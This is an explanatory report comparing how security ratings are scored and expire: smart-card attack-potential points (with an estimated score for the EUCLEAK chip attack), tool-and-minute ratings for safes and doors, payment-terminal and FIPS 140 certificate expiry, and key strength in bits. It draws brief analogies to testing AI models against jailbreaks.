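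The laboratory that did the original evaluation also does the reassessment, and reuses whatever results still apply. This saves work, but the laboratory may have to find fault with its own earlier estimates. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that lasts longer. If the product fails, it withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. The certification body can suspend a certificate in the meantime, normally for up to 42 days and at most for a year, and the company must then tell its customers.

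The product in the re-scoring example would have been certified for resistance to Moderate attackers, which is part of the EU's "high" level of assurance. With 18 points, it would qualify only for "substantial", the lower of the scheme's two levels. Withdrawing the certificate stops the company from promoting the product as certified, but it doesn't recall cards already issued.

### What AI has changed so far

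The catalogue already includes machine learning as a way to extract secrets from a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. The attacker trains a model on measurements from a copy of the chip whose key is known, then uses the model on the target. The older template attack also has a training phase but, unlike machine learning, assumes that the measurements follow a bell-shaped distribution. According to ENISA, machine learning can defeat protected chips that withstand attacks that have no training phase.

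The trained network may need only one measurement of the target when attacking public-key encryption such as RSA. This moves most of the effort into identification. If exploitation used to take several days and now takes less than an hour, the attack loses 4 points and becomes easier to repeat on many cards.

Much of the remaining difficulty is getting a chip to train on, which may be an open sample or a similar product that anyone can buy. ENISA awards 2 points for finding and using a similar product that is not publicly known to work as a substitute, and 5 for a sensitive open sample. The graphics card used for training counts as standard equipment.

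General-purpose AI models could affect more of the score. In a July note, ENISA (2026) warns that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation has shrunk from years to months, and potentially to hours or minutes. One company told the agency that it had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then about 500 a day with the newest AI tools. These figures come from a single company, and the flaws it counted are not necessarily usable in an attack. ENISA also quotes CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, which considers the latest models especially dangerous because they can combine several flaws into a working attack, a task that used to take deep specialist knowledge.

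These abilities mainly reduce the points for time and expertise. In Thiebeauld's original example, they account for 13 of the 26 points. An AI model can help analyse the measurements, but the attacker still needs the chip and the equipment to measure it. The score for a pure software attack depends more heavily on time and expertise, so AI could reduce it by a larger share. O'Donoghue's chain of four flaws could earn at most 12 points for identification, 11 of them for time and expertise. If an AI model enabled a proficient attacker to build the chain in less than a week, identification would earn only 5 points.

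ENISA's definitions partly cover this case. An online AI service would count as equipment, probably standard. The definitions are less clear on how to rate a person with basic training who uses the service to adapt a published attack to a new chip. An expert differs from a proficient attacker in being able to adapt complex attacks, but here the software does much of the adapting. Two laboratories could reasonably give this attacker ratings that differ by 3 points for identification alone.

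In the EU's smart-card method, AI has so far changed the catalogue and the rules for rating attacks that involve training. ENISA does not attribute any change in the points to AI. Its July note does not discuss attack-potential scoring, but it recommends common EU benchmarks for testing what advanced AI models can do in cyberattacks, including simulations of attacks that combine several flaws.

Work on scoring software attacks is under way elsewhere. A working group at GlobalPlatform (2026), O'Donoghue's standards body, wants a rating method that suits these attacks better, a way to handle flaws that evaluators can't prove are exploitable, and a process for checking large amounts of code and long lists of known vulnerabilities in limited time.

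## EUCLEAK: a certified chip broken after 14 years

In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small USB token for logging in to websites. The token stores its keys in a security chip from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips. Roche, a researcher at the French security company NinjaLab, found an attack that the evaluators of certified chips had missed for 14 years. The attacker needs the token for a few minutes, and the computation afterwards took Roche about 24 hours.

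The flaw was in a library of cryptographic functions that Infineon supplies with its chips. Roche counted 77 certifications in the affected chip families from 2010 to 2024, plus 27 smaller updates to existing certificates. Most of the certifications were for resistance to attackers with High attack potential. Those for TPMs, the chips that protect a computer's keys and start-up process, were for resistance to attackers with Moderate attack potential.

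### Uneven timing

To sign a login request, the token picks a random number and uses it only once. Anyone who learns that number can calculate the token's private key from the signature. One step of signing, called modular inversion, is similar to dividing by the random number. The time Infineon's code took for this step varied slightly with the values involved, and a probe held close to the chip can detect these timing differences from the chip's electromagnetic radiation.

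Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying the random number by a second one, called a mask. But the mask was only 32 bits long, while the number it disguised was 256 bits. That left about 4.3 billion possible masks, few enough for a computer to search. Infineon fixed the flaw by making the mask as long as the number.

Roche was surprised that such a sensitive step didn't always take the same time. But Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, and Roche quotes a 2020 paper in which Aldaya, García and Brumley wrote that experts considered it safe in this context because nobody had published an attack on it. Roche knew of no earlier attack either.

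### What the research took

A YubiKey generates its own keys and never reveals them, so a researcher can't easily check whether an analysis is working. Roche therefore bought a Feitian A22, a cheap programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip that let Roche load known keys and run test programs. The card could also verify signatures, which involves the same calculation on public numbers. Infineon had left the mask out of that function because the numbers weren't secret, so Roche could study the calculation without it. The A22, which anyone could buy, served the same purpose as an open sample.

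Roche noticed the uneven timing in early 2022, then paused the project until spring 2023. The first version of the attack failed, and Roche gave up that summer. In early 2024 Roche started again and worked out Infineon's code in more detail, which was the longest part of the project. The attack succeeded on the practice card, the A22, on 21 March, after two years of intermittent work. It succeeded on the real target, a YubiKey, 15 days later, on 5 April.

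The measuring setup cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, Roche used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000 to the cost, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been good enough. Roche opened the plastic case of one token in a few minutes and dug a hole in another in seconds, but did not study how to repair the case so that the owner wouldn't notice.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group tried to reproduce the attack after a client asked it to in late 2024. The team had two weeks and couldn't get a commercial probe in time, so it made one from thin cable, with a loop half a millimetre wide, and supported it with copper tube from a discarded thermocouple. The team also needed a microscope, a precise positioning stage, an oscilloscope and three amplifiers.

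The team recorded the signal that contains the leak, but ran out of time before recovering a key. Kondziela calls this a successful replication, although it covers only the measuring half of the attack. The work shows that a skilled team can do without the commercial probe, but not how long the team would have needed to extract a key.

### An estimated score

Roche does not give the attack a score. The table below is an unofficial estimate that applies the smart-card points to Roche's account.

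| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | over one month: 5 | under one day: 3 | Roche worked in several spells over two years; the final computation takes between an hour and a day |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 | Roche devised a new attack; the next attacker follows a script |
| Knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 | Roche worked without Infineon's source code |
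| Access | under 10 chips: 0 | under 10 chips: 0 | a few devices are enough |
| Equipment | specialized: 3 | specialized: 4 | ENISA lists workstations for recording electromagnetic signals as specialized |
| Open samples | restricted: 2 | – | the A22 was on open sale, but nobody had publicly identified it as a substitute |
| Subtotal | 15 | 9 | |

The total is 24, which is Enhanced-Basic, one point short of Moderate and seven short of High.

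The equipment could also count as standard rather than specialized, because a setup costing about €10,000 is at the limit between the two classes. ENISA applies the limit to the price of each tool or workstation, so the individual parts may be well below it. With standard equipment, the attack would lose two points in each phase and score 20, which is Basic. With the €30,000 oscilloscope, which Roche considered unnecessary, the equipment is clearly specialized.

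Other choices would raise the total:

- If the exploitation phase takes slightly more than a day, the total is 25, which is Moderate.
- If identification took over four months of actual work and needed experts in two separate fields, the total is 27.
- If the second attacker has to be an expert and needs two to four weeks, as NCC Group's experience might suggest, the total is 29.

The second and third changes together would give 32, enough to pass at the High level. But the third change is hard to justify, because NCC Group's team worked from a published paper rather than the complete script that the method assumes. Without that change, the product fails. The official verdict seems to have been similar, at least for the TPMs. heise online's *EUCLEAK*, a news report on the aftermath, explains that some products needed new certificates because they met the security criteria only with updated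 software.

### Fixes, and devices that can't be fixed

On 19 April 2024, Roche informed Infineon, Feitian, Yubico (the token's maker), and the French and German cybersecurity agencies. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own. It began shipping tokens with the new library on 21 May, according to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024). Infineon told Roche on 26 July that it had a working fix.

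Earlier that month, while the flaw was still confidential, a new certificate for chips in the same family as the YubiKey's had excluded all of Infineon's cryptographic libraries. The chip remained certified, but the certificate no longer covered the flawed code.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, then issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated firmware. A spokesperson told heise online that some other products could also be updated, while others might need "risk management".

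Newer chips received a corrected library too. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a conference talk, lists new versions for three chip families and for the TPMs, but none for the oldest family, which includes the YubiKey's chip. Buyers still have to check which version a product contains. One BSI certificate, valid until July 2030, lists a corrected version alongside three older ones that Roche identifies as affected.

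In most products, nobody can update the library once the device is in use. Yubico does not allow firmware updates on its tokens because it believes updates could introduce new vulnerabilities. A YubiKey with the old firmware therefore stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it. Yubico rated the flaw as moderate, with a severity of 4.9, and had no active replacement programme. It told customers to keep hold of their tokens, promptly deregister any they lose, and use other signature methods where they have the choice.

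The flaw's effect on other products with Infineon chips varied. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirms that the company's iShield Key 1 tokens with older firmware have the flaw. Feitian had moved to its own library years earlier, and NinjaLab notes that the A22 is no longer on sale. Some German identity cards contain Infineon chips from the affected series, but their online function is not vulnerable, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

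### An upper limit on effort

The evaluators missed the EUCLEAK attack. An attacker with Roche's idea could probably have broken the chip years earlier with a similar score, because the flaw had been in the library since at least 2010 and the 2013 scoring rules already classed a high-end oscilloscope as specialized. Better tools therefore don't explain EUCLEAK, though they do explain why the score fell in Thiebeauld's example.

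A successful attack doesn't rule out an easier one, so the score of the easiest known attack is only an upper limit on the effort needed to break a product. A High certificate nevertheless encourages users to treat 31 points as a lower limit. By the estimate above, that limit was about seven points too high for Infineon's library.

The evaluators had some advantages over Roche, including access to the source code. But they had to spread about three person-months over every kind of attack, while Roche kept returning to a single suspicion. At three person-months each, the 77 certifications would total about 19 person-years, although the real figure is probably much lower because later evaluations can reuse earlier results.

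The 77 certifications were also far from independent. According to Roche, the same laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all the evaluations. If each evaluation were independent and had a 5% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all 77 would miss it would be 0.95⁷⁷, or about 2%. If reused results and shared assumptions made the 77 evaluations equivalent to only ten independent checks of the library, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A long record of certificates from one laboratory is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent evaluations would be.

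Outside researchers had found flaws in certified chips before. One was in how Infineon's TPMs generated RSA keys. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimate that recovering a 2,048-bit key would take about 50 years on a single commercial PC, or a month on 600 processors. According to STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation*, another team recovered signing keys from the company's TPMs by timing thousands of signatures, and the company responded with certified firmware updates.

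### Whether the attack matters in practice

Yubico argues that the flaw is complex to exploit because the attacker needs the token itself, specialized equipment, knowledge of the accounts to target, and in some cases a password or PIN. The attacker must also repeat the measurements for each account. A website that checks the token's built-in counter can detect a copy when the real owner logs in after the copy has been used. Roche agrees that using a vulnerable token is still safer than using none, because tokens mainly protect against phishing, which attackers can do remotely.

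This is a good reason for most users to keep their tokens, but it doesn't justify the High rating. That rating is supposed to cover skilled attackers who have a laboratory and physical possession of the chip, and the 24 points already include Roche's skill and equipment. ENISA also assumes that attackers can keep the product for as long as they like, so the need for physical access adds no points.

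For the same reason, the score is the same whether the measurements require ten minutes or ten hours of access to the token, if the whole attack falls within the same time band. Roche and colleagues needed a Google token for about ten hours when they attacked it in 2021. An attack that needs only a few minutes is much more dangerous, because the attacker could borrow the token and return it before the owner notices, provided the case looks undamaged.

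If its testers missed an easy jailbreak, an AI developer would have less protection than a chip maker, because users can reach a deployed model over the internet. Retesting with newer tools might not help, since the same team could overlook the same weakness. EUCLEAK is a reason to bring in testers with different methods, and to let some of them investigate one suspected weakness for longer than a normal evaluation allows.

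## Safes and security doors: minutes of resistance against a named tool set

Testers of safes and security doors have less to estimate than smart-card evaluators. They attack the product with tools from a published list and time how long it takes to get in.

UL 687, an American standard for safes, and LPS 1175, a British standard for doors, shutters, fences and other barriers, both give ratings that state a set of tools and how many minutes the product resists them. EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes and strongrooms, combines the tools and minutes into a single total.

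### Working time

The name of a UL 687 class describes the test. Standards.ie, an online standards shop, lists classes from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. TL stands for an attack with tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL adds explosives. The number is how many minutes the safe must resist the attack. In classes marked X6, the testers may attack the door and the whole body of the safe, while in the others they attack only the door and front face. A TL-30 rating therefore doesn't measure how long the back of the safe would last.

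The minutes are net working time, which runs only while the testers are using a tool on the safe. The retailer Dean Safe's *Truth About TL Ratings* explains that if a drill bit breaks, the clock stops until the testers have replaced it. A 15-minute rating therefore represents a much longer real attack. For TL-30, two testers have 30 minutes of net working time, according to the safe maker American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*.

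*LPS 1175* (2020), a standard from the British testing and certification company BRE Global, limits both the working time and the total length of each test. For a ten-minute rating, the testers get ten minutes of working time within at most 30 minutes overall, including rest and tool changes. A door can therefore pass after only eight minutes of cutting if the testers spend the other 22 resting and changing discs.

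The minutes also depend on what counts as getting in. A TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails once testers open the door or make a hole of six square inches (about 39 cm²), according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. For most doors and barriers under LPS 1175, testers have to get a block 40 cm wide and 22.5 cm deep, roughly the size of a person's body, through the opening. Times under the two standards therefore can't be compared.

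### Eight tool kits

An LPS 1175 rating consists of a letter for the tool kit and a number for the minutes of resistance. A door rated E5 withstood kit E for five minutes. Eight kits and six times (1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes) give 48 possible ratings. The table gives examples of what each kit adds, along with the single-number rating that BRE Global used for the corresponding level until 2019.

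| Kit | Examples of tools | Attackers | Tools per attacker | Old rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | screwdriver, pliers, knife | 1 | 2.5 kg | SR1 (A1) |
| B | claw hammer, 3.6 V drill | 1 | 5 kg | SR2 (B3) |
| C | crowbar, 12 V drill, small gas torch | 1 | 10 kg | SR3 (C5) |
| D | sledgehammer, 12 V grinder | 1 | 20 kg | SR4 (D10) |
| E | 18 V grinder, circular saw | 1 | 25 kg | SR5 (E10) |
| F | 36 V power tools, pickaxe | 2 | 25 kg | SR6 (F10) |
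| G | 54 V power tools, petrol chainsaw | 2 | 25 kg | SR7 (G10) |
| H | oxyacetylene cutter, concrete chainsaw | 2 | 25 kg | SR8 (H20) |

Before each attack, the testers choose tools from the kit, up to the weight limit. They may try out several methods, then use the one they expect to be fastest. BRE Global forbids manufacturers from putting the rating where someone on the attack side could read it while the door is closed.

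### Resistance units

EN 1143-1 measures a safe in resistance units. The Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) contains the full text of the 2012 European edition, which gives this formula for each attack:

resistance value = (total minutes × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values

The tool coefficient, measured in units per minute, represents noise, smoke and other effects that could give a burglar away. It rises from 5 for the lightest category of tools to 7.5, 10, 15 and finally 35 for the heaviest. The basic value is fixed for each tool, however long the testers use it, and covers the difficulty of obtaining the tool, bringing it to the site and operating it. The clock for each tool runs only while the tool is touching the safe.

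In a hypothetical test, two testers drill a ring of holes in the wall of a safe and then break out the middle. The times are invented, but the coefficients and basic values come from the 2012 edition.

| Tool | Minutes | Coefficient | Basic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer drill, up to 800 W | 3 | 7.5 | 11 |
| Carbide-tipped drill bit | – | – | 2 |
| Building hammer, up to 1,350 W | 6 | 10 | 25 |
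| Chisel bit | – | – | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 10 (the highest) | 42 |

The result is 9 × 10 + 42 = 132 resistance units. The formula applies the highest coefficient to all nine minutes, including the three with the lighter drill.

Each grade sets one minimum for partial access, a hole big enough for a round block 12.5 cm across, and another for complete access, a much larger hole or an open door. Grade III requires 80 units for partial access and 120 for complete access, grade IV requires 120 and 180, and grade V requires 180 and 270. The scale for safes continues to grade X, which requires 900 and 1,350. If the invented attack was the easiest way to make the small hole, and complete access took 200 units, the safe would be grade IV.

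A better tool can lower a safe's grade. If a newer hammer within the same power limit finished the job in four minutes instead of six, the result would be 7 × 10 + 42 = 112 units, and the safe would drop to grade III.

The formula also shows when a heavier tool is worth using. The lighter type of building hammer has a coefficient of 7.5 and a basic value of 11, plus 3 for its chisel bit. If it could make the hole by itself in 14 minutes, the attack would score 119 units. The heavier hammer and its bit have basic values totaling 29, and would have to finish in under nine minutes to score lower.

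### Cordless tools and the 2019 editions

A burglar with a mains-powered grinder needs a socket or a generator at the site, while a cordless grinder works anywhere. Issue 8 of LPS 1175 replaced Issue 7 in January 2019, after about nine years. The latest change behind the revision was the growing power and availability of battery tools, according to International Security Expo's *LPS 1175 Issue 8* (2021), an article by a security company that spoke to BRE's Richard Flint.

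BRE Global replaced the mains-powered tools in kits E to G with battery and petrol ones, and replaced the hand drill in kit B with a 3.6 V electric drill. It also added a second attacker for kits F to H and limited the weight of tools each attacker could choose.

The larger change was to rate tools and time separately. Under Issue 7, the two mostly rose together, from one minute against the lightest kit to 20 minutes against the heaviest. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* points out that a buyer who wanted five minutes of resistance had to choose SR3, even if they did not need protection against kit C.

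BRE had also concluded that pairing heavier tools with longer times didn't match what intruders do. People with more powerful tools don't necessarily stay longer, and many bring them to finish sooner. Manufacturers also couldn't realistically make products that resisted heavy tools for that long, which left SR6, SR7 and SR8 unusable in practice. Under Issue 8, a manufacturer can have a door certified for three or five minutes against the heaviest kits.

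The European committee for safes considered a similar update and then made it optional. *Secure storage units* (2017), the European draft published by the Slovenian standards institute (SIST), noted that the list of attack tools had not changed since the first edition of EN 1143-1. It would have updated the list for everyone, including the entries for electric tools, disc cutters and circular saws. It warned that buyers could usually regard safes tested under earlier editions as less secure than those tested under the new one.

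The final edition came out in April 2019, and BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019) lists its changes. (BSI here is the British Standards Institution, not the German agency with the same initials.) The edition put the new tools in a separate annex, and a safe that passes a test with them has "T2" after its grade. It added only a power supply, a plug and a cable connector to the original list, and it removed the warning about older safes.

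The committee had handled new threats this way before, adding an optional "GAS" mark in the 2012 edition for cash-machine safes that withstand a gas explosion, alongside existing marks for explosives and core drilling. Optional marks keep the plain grades comparable over time, but a safe can still earn a plain grade today against a tool list that mostly predates the 2012 edition. A buyer also can't tell from a missing T2 mark whether the safe failed the test or never took it.

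### Products with older ratings

Neither revision made manufacturers retest the products they had already sold. BRE audits manufacturers to check that products certified to LPS 1175, including those certified to Issues 5 and 6, still perform as they did under the issue they were tested to, but it doesn't test them against newer tools. According to the International Security Expo article, British law requires manufacturers to state which issue a certificate refers to. On its *General Security* page, Secured by Design, the British police scheme for security products, names Issue 8.2 as the latest revision it accepts, but considers some older issues still relevant "for historical reasons".

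BRE Global's comparison of old and new ratings matches SR6 with F10, but the SR6 test used one attacker, while F10 uses two attackers and battery tools that the old kit lacked. Passing SR6 therefore does not show that a door would pass F10. SR2 and B3 differ less, though the B3 kit has an electric drill where the SR2 kit had a hand drill.

The 2019 edition of the standard for safes replaced the 2012 one, and national standards bodies had to withdraw conflicting standards by October 2019. Estonia's did so on 2 May, according to EVS's *Secure storage units* (2012). A safe already in use keeps the plate inside its door that lists the standard, grade and year of manufacture. Since the main list of tools hardly changed, a grade IV safe from 2013 and one from 2020 without the T2 mark passed much the same tool test.

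### A total or a pair

A single total makes products easy to rank, and an insurer can link it to the value of the contents. But a buyer can't work out the minutes from the total. The invented safe scored 132 units because the testers got through in nine minutes with a drill and a heavy hammer. Another safe could score 132 after almost 16 minutes of work with the lighter hammer alone, since (132 − 14) ÷ 7.5 is about 15.7. Guards who take 12 minutes to arrive would be too late to stop the first attack but in time to stop the second, yet the plate on each safe shows only that it is grade IV.

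When a rating pairs a tool set with a number of minutes, the buyer can compare the minutes with the guards' response time. Minutes also add up across barriers. BRE Global suggests two F5 layers, one behind the other, for a buyer who needs ten minutes against kit F. Resistance units can't simply be added, because a burglar who brings tools for the first barrier already has them for the second. Two walls like the one in the invented test, attacked in turn with the same tools, would give 18 × 10 + 42 = 222 units, less than the 264 you get by adding their separate scores.

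Many pairs of tool set and time have no clear order. A D10 door lasted longer than an E5 door but against weaker tools, so the better choice depends on the expected burglar. A total score ranks products the same way for every buyer, using weights the committee chose. The smart-card points do the same across more factors.

A rating that gives both a time and a tool set also stays informative for longer. "Five minutes against kit C, Issue 7" remains true of an old door, and a buyer can look up the kit and see that it contains no modern cordless grinder. The buyer still won't know how long the door would resist one.

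An old total doesn't show that information, and its weights can also go out of date. If heavy building hammers became so common that the committee cut their basic value from 25 to 11, the invented safe would score 118 and fall to grade III. A laboratory could make this correction without a new test because its report records every tool and time, but a buyer who has only the plate could not.

An AI developer could likewise report a test result as a length of time and a list of tools. For the power-station insider, the developer might report that two programmers using the listed tools did not reach the 10% success rate in four weeks. That statement would remain true after the hobbyists' program came out, and any reader could see that the program was not on the list.

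### Drawings and unlisted tools

The testers know far more about the product than most burglars do. Under both European standards, the manufacturer supplies drawings that show the locks, joints and reinforced areas, and the testers study them before choosing where to attack. The ratings don't adjust for this, whereas smart-card evaluators award points for inside knowledge. The 2012 edition of EN 1143-1 says that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the tests. It also says that the results depend on the testing team's skill, so a rating could still be too high if the team misses a weak spot.

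The fixed tool list can also make a rating too generous. A safe tester has no number for a tool outside the tables, whereas a smart-card evaluator who discovers a new kind of attack can score it. EN 1143-1 partly covers improvised equipment through a category for specially made tools, within limits on weight and power. But its table for building hammers stops at 1,350 watts, so the grade doesn't cover a more powerful hammer. Testers also may not pick the lock during the tool attack test. LPS 1175 excludes explosives, chemicals and ramming with a vehicle, and its rating for a fence doesn't cover climbing over the fence.

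A test with a fixed tool list can become tougher as tools improve. BRE Global defines the grinder in kit E by its voltage and disc size but doesn't limit its power, so a stronger 18-volt grinder makes the kit more dangerous without any revision of the standard. Two doors certified as E5 several years apart may have been tested with grinders of quite different power.

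## Payment terminals, cryptographic modules and keys: ratings with an end date

A safe keeps its grade for as long as someone uses it, no matter how much burglars' tools improve. But the ratings of payment terminals, encryption products that governments buy, and encryption keys expire on a published date. A rating can end without anyone proving that the product has become weak, but someone has to choose the date years ahead.

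### Two minimums for payment terminals

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded, approves the terminals where customers enter their PINs. Under its PIN Transaction Security (PTS) requirements, laboratories score attacks in points for the identification and exploitation phases, much as they do for smart cards. But the council sets two minimums, one for both phases together and one for exploitation alone.

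The consulting firm Grant Thornton compared versions 4 and 5 of the requirements and gave the minimum scores for requirement D1. For a class of secure card reader introduced in version 5, an attack must rate at least 26 points, including at least 13 for exploitation. For other classes, the minimums are 20 and 10.

The second minimum is there because the smart-card total doesn't show how easily an attack spreads. Under the 26-and-13 rule, a reader fails if an attack on it scores 22 for identification and 4 for exploitation, but just passes if its easiest attack scores 13 for each. Thiebeauld's attack on an encryption key, with 17 and 9 points, would also meet the total but fail on exploitation. Terminals have their own scoring table, so these comparisons only illustrate the rule. The rule suits terminals because a gang that has learned to tap one model can repeat the attack in every shop that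 uses it. A similar rule for jailbreaks would fail an AI model if anyone could paste in a working prompt in a minute, even if the prompt had taken weeks to develop.

### When approvals expire

Each version of the PTS requirements has an expiry date that applies to all devices approved under it. The table combines dates from the payment security company Bluefin, the checkout system seller NCR Voyix (2025), and Moneris' *V400m*, a page about a single version 5 terminal.

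| Version | Approvals expire | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 April 2014 | – |
| 2 | 30 April 2017 | – |
| 3 | 30 April 2020 | to 30 April 2021 |
| 4 | 30 April 2023 | to April 2024 |
| 5 | 30 April 2026 | – |

Because the expiry date is set for each version of the requirements, two devices approved under the same version can keep their approvals for very different lengths of time. Version 3 came out in April 2010 and version 4 in June 2013, according to the change history in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022). A terminal approved as soon as version 3 came out could keep its approval for 11 years, while one approved under version 3 in June 2013 had less than eight.

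The end dates can also change. The council and Visa each postponed their version 3 deadlines by a year because of supply problems during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to VikingCloud's *PTS POI v3 Device Expiration*. The council has extended version 6 twice. It had planned to stop approving new devices under that version on 30 June 2024, but in April 2024 it moved the deadline to June 2025 and added 12 months to the life of version 6 approvals (PCI Security Standards Council, *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements*, 2024). Thirteen days before the new deadline, it announced a further extension to go with the publication of version 7, because it wants manufacturers to have a 12-month overlap between major versions to adjust their designs (PCI Security Standards Council, *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements*, 2025). These reasons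 for delay are sensible, but they are unrelated to how hard the older terminals are to attack.

A merchant doesn't automatically have to stop using a terminal when its approval expires. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?* says that each card brand decides whether merchants may buy or use devices with expired approvals, and tells merchants to ask the brand or the bank that handles their card payments.

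In practice, suppliers tend to stop new sales and leave installed devices alone. NCR's *Hardware End of Support* (2021) allows expired models to be sold or deployed only to repair or replace the same product, but terminals bought and installed before the expiry date remain compliant. Changes to an expired model can still be evaluated if payment processors have found no vulnerability in it. According to Tevora's *PCI Compliance for Legacy Devices*, merchants can also use expired terminals for up to five years in a system that the council has validated for encrypting card data from the terminal to the payment processor.

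An expiry date of this kind mainly controls which terminals enter the market. Terminals already in shops stay in use until they wear out or a card brand requires their replacement.

### Retiring cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that does a product's encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validate modules against the FIPS 140 standard. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require encryption, and NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unprotected. FIPS 140 has four security levels but doesn't assign points for attacker effort, so it is relevant here for how NIST retires certificates.

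A certificate normally lasts five years. NIST also set a final date for all certificates under FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version of the standard. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives the schedule. The US government approved the successor, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and laboratories could submit modules for it from September 2020. From April 2022, NIST took no more submissions for new FIPS 140-2 certificates. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were to move to a "historical" list after 21 September 2026.

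*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the move on the day it happened. Two earlier counts allow an estimate of how many modules it affected. hackidle's *NIST CMVP API*, an unofficial copy of NIST's database, contained 1,084 active modules across FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 in mid-April 2026. By July, 614 had full FIPS 140-3 certification, according to FedRAMP, the US programme that authorizes cloud services for government use. Subtracting gives about 470 active FIPS 140-2 modules in April, or somewhat more, because the FIPS 140-3 total was probably lower then. Some of these would have reached their own five-year limit over the summer, so the September move probably retired several hundred at once.

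Agencies can keep a historical module in an existing system after assessing the risk themselves, but shouldn't put it in a new one. NIST's *Validated Modules* distinguishes "historical" from "revoked", which means the validation no longer counts at all. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page advises agencies to keep using their FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements become available.

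Replacements arrived slowly, although NIST had published the date more than five years ahead. FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review in July 2026 and another 234 in laboratories. NIST's own part of the process rose from an average of 367 days under FIPS 140-2 to 542 under FIPS 140-3, according to NIST figures cited in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025). Gervis runs a company that sells a quicker route to certification and so has a reason to stress the delay, but FedRAMP also acknowledges the backlog.

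A cloud company whose new module was still waiting for certification could stay on the old module or switch to the new one early. FedRAMP told companies to record either choice as an open vulnerability and declined to recommend one. The new module might well be the more secure of the two, even without a certificate.

The queue also delays defences against new threats. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. It received a certificate covering them about 19 months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). In December, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main quantum-resistant algorithms.

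### Security strength in bits

Ratings of encryption keys come closest to measuring attacker effort alone. An algorithm has a security strength of *n* bits if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. The rating excludes the skill, access and special equipment an attack requires. It also excludes secrecy of design, since cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm.

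A key's strength in bits is often much lower than its length. With a good symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, an attacker can do little better than try every key, so a 128-bit key gives about 128 bits of strength. An attacker can break an elliptic-curve key in roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit key also gives about 128 bits (√(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸). RSA keys must be longer still, because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, rates a 3,072-bit RSA key at 128 bits. The common 2,048-bit RSA key gives about 112 bits.

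NIST sets end dates for these strengths. Its draft plan of November 2024 would have deprecated RSA and elliptic-curve signatures with 112 bits of strength after 2030 (users could continue at their own risk) and disallowed them after 2035. The 2030 date would not have applied to signatures with at least 128 bits, according to a copy of the draft's table circulated by NAESB, a standards board for the North American energy industry. The final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), was published in October 2026. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 at every approved key size.

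US federal agencies must move faster on their most sensitive systems, which need quantum-resistant key agreement by 31 December 2030. The government's target for finishing the whole migration remains 2035. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, adds that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

### The decay rule

If computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, a short formula gives the date on which a key, or any other protection rated by effort, becomes too weak. Suppose an attack costs E₀ today and its cost halves every *d* months. After *t* months it costs

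E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/d)

The rating has to end when this cost reaches E*, the most that the attacker in question could spend. Setting E(t) equal to E* and solving for *t* gives

t = d × log₂(E₀/E*)

Only the ratio of the effort an attack requires to the attacker's budget matters, so both can be measured in dollars, hours or operations. For example, if an attack costs $1 million, the attacker has $50,000 and the cost halves every 18 months, the protection lasts 18 × log₂(20), or about 78 months. If the cost halved every nine months, the protection would last only 39 months. An error in the starting cost matters less, since overestimating it by a factor of two means the protection ends one halving time earlier than predicted.

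Each time the cost of an attack halves, a key effectively loses one bit of strength. If that happens every 18 months, the key loses about 6.7 bits in ten years. At that rate, if the strongest attacker can manage 2⁸⁰ operations today, a key with 112 bits of strength has 32 bits to spare and would last 48 years, and one with 128 bits would last 72.

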